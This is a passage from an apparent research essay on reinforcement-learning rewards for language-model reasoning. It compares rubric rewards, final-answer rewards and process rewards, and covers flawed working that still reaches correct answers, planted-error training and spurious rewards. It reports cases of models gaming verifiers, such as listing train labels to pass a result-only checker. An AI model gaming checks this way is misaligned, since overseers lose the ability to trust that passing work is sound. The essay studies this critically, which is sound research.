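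This is hard to reconcile with the paper's more striking figures. Miracle steps, where the right value appears without a derivation, fell from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. These counts leave out every solution that Gemini gave full marks on the rubric, because Mang and colleagues reason that a rubric reward can't correct a flaw the rubric misses. But one of the two models was trained to score well on rubrics, so the exclusion probably removes more of its flawed solutions than of the other model's. The true fall in miracle steps may be smaller than the reported 71%.

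Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training data, and determined which solutions counted as verified. If training taught the model to write solutions that Gemini would accept even when they were unsound, Verified Pass@N would overstate the improvement. The human labels are fairly reassuring. Among solutions that humans labeled unsound, Gemini accepted 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the other. It also rejected about one in six sound solutions from each model.

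I would still be cautious about the absolute levels at N = 1,024, because one wrongly accepted solution is enough for a problem to count.

If Gemini accepts 3% of unsound solutions, and a problem has 50 unsound solutions with the right answer, the chance that at least one passes is about 78%. Such errors probably don't explain the difference between the two models, since Gemini was, if anything, more lenient towards the one trained on final answers.

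Besides scoring the working, the rubric reward gives partial credit, so eight failed attempts at a problem can earn eight different scores, while the final-answer reward gives all eight a zero. The rubric scorer also learned from Gemini, a much stronger model than the one being trained. Either difference could raise accuracy even if rewarding sound reasoning had no effect.

### More errors that leave the answer unchanged

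Rewarding the working increased one kind of error, outcome irrelevance, from 67 cases to 118. This category is the closest to masking by a last operation, such as taking the absolute value when a question asks for |x|.

Mang and colleagues see this as a side effect of more detailed reasoning, since longer working leaves more room for small slips. Their example is the question about a point that is reflected and shifted six times. The rubric-trained model correctly showed that two rounds bring the point back to its start, so six rounds do too. It then checked its answer by working through the rounds in order, and wrote (7, 1) where it should have written (7, 3). The next value it wrote, (−7, −1), is correct, but (7, 1) would have led to (−7, 1). The error didn't affect the argument for the answer, which was already complete.

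A slip like that matters much less than a sign error in the derivation itself. It is unclear how many of the 118 cases are that harmless, and longer working is only one possible reason for the rise.

Part of the rise from 67 to 118 cases may reflect more correct answers, because the category covers only solutions with correct answers. The rubric-trained model had 13% more correct answers in the human-labelled sample, and the same increase here would raise the count from 67 to about 76. If slips per line stayed constant, the working would have to be about 55% longer to account for the rest of the rise. The solutions did get longer during training. Mang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.24 between length and verified correctness, which fits their explanation, but models tend to write more on hard problems, where they also make more mistakes. Comparing errors per line on the same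 problems would be a better test.

Another possibility is that one flaw replaced another. If the rubric penalises a jump to the answer, a model that can't derive the answer may learn to write a faulty derivation that reaches it. Miracle steps fell by 125 and outcome irrelevance rose by 51, which is consistent with this explanation. This would be worse than a few extra slips, since the error would be in the main argument.

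The rubric may also penalise these errors too lightly. It awards points for required steps, so an error elsewhere may lose no points. That would explain why training didn't remove the errors, but not why they increased. It would also mean that some solutions containing these errors got full marks and were not counted, so the rise could be larger than reported.

Length seems the most likely main cause, and an experiment with a much smaller model gives this some support. Palandye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the GSM8K word problems with several rewards. Their process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched the reference solution. They used GPT-4o to label the types of error, and separately measured whether the working was free of contradictions and unsupported jumps.

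| Reward | Accuracy | Valid working (45 questions) | Deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 steps |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 steps |
| 90% process, 10% final answer | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 steps |

The abstract says process-only training produced more valid steps than final-answer training, but the table shows the opposite. The longest working was also the least valid, and adding a small reward for the answer was associated with shorter and sounder solutions. The validity figures are based on few cases, with 10 and 18 valid solutions in the first two rows. The process reward compared numbers without checking the logic, so it could reward correct but pointless steps.

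The right mixture may depend on the task. With 10% process reward and 90% final-answer reward, accuracy in the same experiment fell to 49.3%, lower than with final-answer reward alone. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), however, reports that final-answer reward alone reduced performance on abductive problems (working back from observations to an explanation) to below its level before this training, and that a process weight of 20% restored it.

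### A smaller reward for flawed solutions

Ding and colleagues still check the answer, but they reduce the reward for a correct answer if the working is flawed. A correct answer with sound working gets 1, a correct answer with flawed working gets 0, and a wrong answer gets −1.

Under GRPO, the effect of the middle score changes as the model improves. In the earlier group of eight, with two sound, two masked and four wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.25, so the masked answers get a positive advantage of +0.30. If the model later produces five sound, two masked and one wrong, the mean is 0.5 and the masked answers get −0.71. Their advantage turns negative once sound answers outnumber wrong ones. This is consistent with Ding and colleagues' view that flawed solutions help a weak model and hold back a stronger one.

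The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter detector to find the flawed solutions, using labels from Qwen3-32B. With this reward, the share of correct answers that had flawed solutions fell during training, whereas it stayed near 30% with the ordinary reward. Accuracy was also higher at nearly every checkpoint on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of difficult science questions. In a preliminary run, they gave flawed solutions the same −1 as wrong answers, which also beat the ordinary reward in the end, but the gains came more slowly at first.

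Ding and colleagues report these improvements without a larger token budget, so penalising flawed working need not make solutions much longer. But they treat all flaws as one group, so errors with no effect on the answer could have increased while the total fell, as Mang and colleagues found.

### Recovering from a planted error

A final-answer reward might also teach a model to repair mistakes, if it has to start from one during training. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o-mini wrote the first step of a solution with one deliberate error, and Qwen3-4B had to continue from there. The prompt told it to correct any errors it noticed. Training ran for 150 steps of GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise.

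Some versions of the model trained with planted calculation errors, such as flipped signs, some with planted reasoning errors, such as misapplied rules, and some with both. A control version trained with neither. Each figure below is the number of correct answers out of 100.

| Errors planted in training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31 | 20 |
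| None | 41 | 19 |
| Calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| Reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| Both | 41 | 24 |

Amjith and colleagues write in their abstract that mixed training "substantially" outperformed the control, but the difference was five problems, 24 against 19. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, and they acknowledge that the error bars overlap. The suggestion that ordinary training made the model less robust rests on a difference of one problem, 19 against 20.

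Even if the gain is real, the scores can't show whether the model corrected the error or bypassed it. One planted step gave the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n. The mistake is easy to notice, because the wrong formula gives 360° for a square instead of 90°. A model would earn a score of 1 if it corrected the formula and carried on, but also if it left the false formula in place and wrote the correct angle for a seven-sided polygon, 900/7 degrees, from memory.

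Amjith and colleagues logged the models' reasoning during training, so a reader could count the repairs. A more targeted experiment would plant sign errors in area problems and have the curves cross in half of them, so that taking the absolute value there gives a wrong answer. A model that learned to repair the error should improve on both halves, while one that learned to patch it should improve only where the curves don't cross.

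Before settling on the final-answer reward, the team tried a language model judge that gave partial credit for early steps. Accuracy was 31% with the judge and 34% with the answer check. The difference is small, but a process reward is limited by the quality of its judge.

### When a checker teaches a shortcut

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* gives stronger evidence about what models can learn from a result-only checker. Two copies of Olmo-3-7B trained for about 500 steps on the puzzles about eastbound trains, each with a different checker. One checker accepted any output that labelled the given trains correctly. The other renamed the trains and cars first, so a list such as "train0 goes east" failed, while a rule such as "trains with a red car go east" still worked.

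With the first checker, the model's scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original puzzles kept rising while the score on the renamed ones stalled. By the end, they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the second checker, no gap appeared. Only the checker differed, so this is good evidence that the first checker caused the shortcut.

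The comparison between released models is less clear. Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano used the shortcut on 368 and GPT-5 used it on 4. Olmo-3 32B never used it despite training with verifiable rewards, but Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more of that training, used it 13 times.

A list of labels is more like a tuned constant than like masking in the narrow sense, because it contains no wrong value for a later operation to hide. Like the constant, it fits the cases that the checker examines and fails on new ones. The remedy was to rename the trains, which, like changing the interval in the area problem, tests the answer on new cases without reading the working.

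No published training experiment appears to count how often models add absolute values, clips or tuned constants before and after training. The closest is in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, where Zhang (2026) measured how often training rewarded wrong programs. Zhang trained three small models, two of them built for coding, on 250 Python tasks for 400 steps. One reward used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang did five runs with each reward.

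For the main model, the share of rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones did not clearly increase during training. It was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. The share was also flat for another model and fell for the third. About half of these programs were actually wrong, and most of the rest failed because of problems with the extra tests. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. On new tasks, the model trained with the weaker tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind.

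Training rewarded wrong programs but did not make them noticeably more common, at least in short runs with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The errors went undetected because there were too few tests, not because a final operation removed a wrong value.

The results of the two experiments may differ because the errors were of different kinds. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can find and repeat whatever triggers the error. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time.

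Listing labels is a single trick that works on every puzzle, whereas Zhang's wrong programs had no trick in common. On the task that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. This contrast suggests that a habit of dropping minus signs from areas should spread more easily than a coincidence such as 7/22 and 9/20 having the same sum, though nobody has tested this.

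### Gains that the reward did not teach

A model can also improve for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rewards, some deliberately useless. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
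| The most common answer among the model's earlier attempts | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so it must already have had much of the ability. Shao and colleagues point to its tendency to reason in Python code, which it writes but can't run. Before training, 65% of its answers used code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training, the share using code was around 90% or more. But this increase can't explain the whole improvement. If every answer had used code, and such answers were right as often as before, accuracy would have risen by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%.

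Researchers disagree about the rest. One proposal is that GRPO's clipping of updates strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that its own training data did not overlap with the model's, and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the prompt draws out useful behaviour that the model already has, and some random updates happen to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

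The useless rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models. They also did little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the model. Every reward except the one for correct answers changed the model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

In the rubric experiment, Mang and colleagues compared two trained models, so the effect of training in general can't explain the whole difference between them. But they tested a Qwen model on MATH500 and AIME 2024, where uninformative rewards have produced large gains for another Qwen model. Training a third copy on rubric scores shuffled at random among the solutions would show how much of the improvement depended on accurate scoring of the working.
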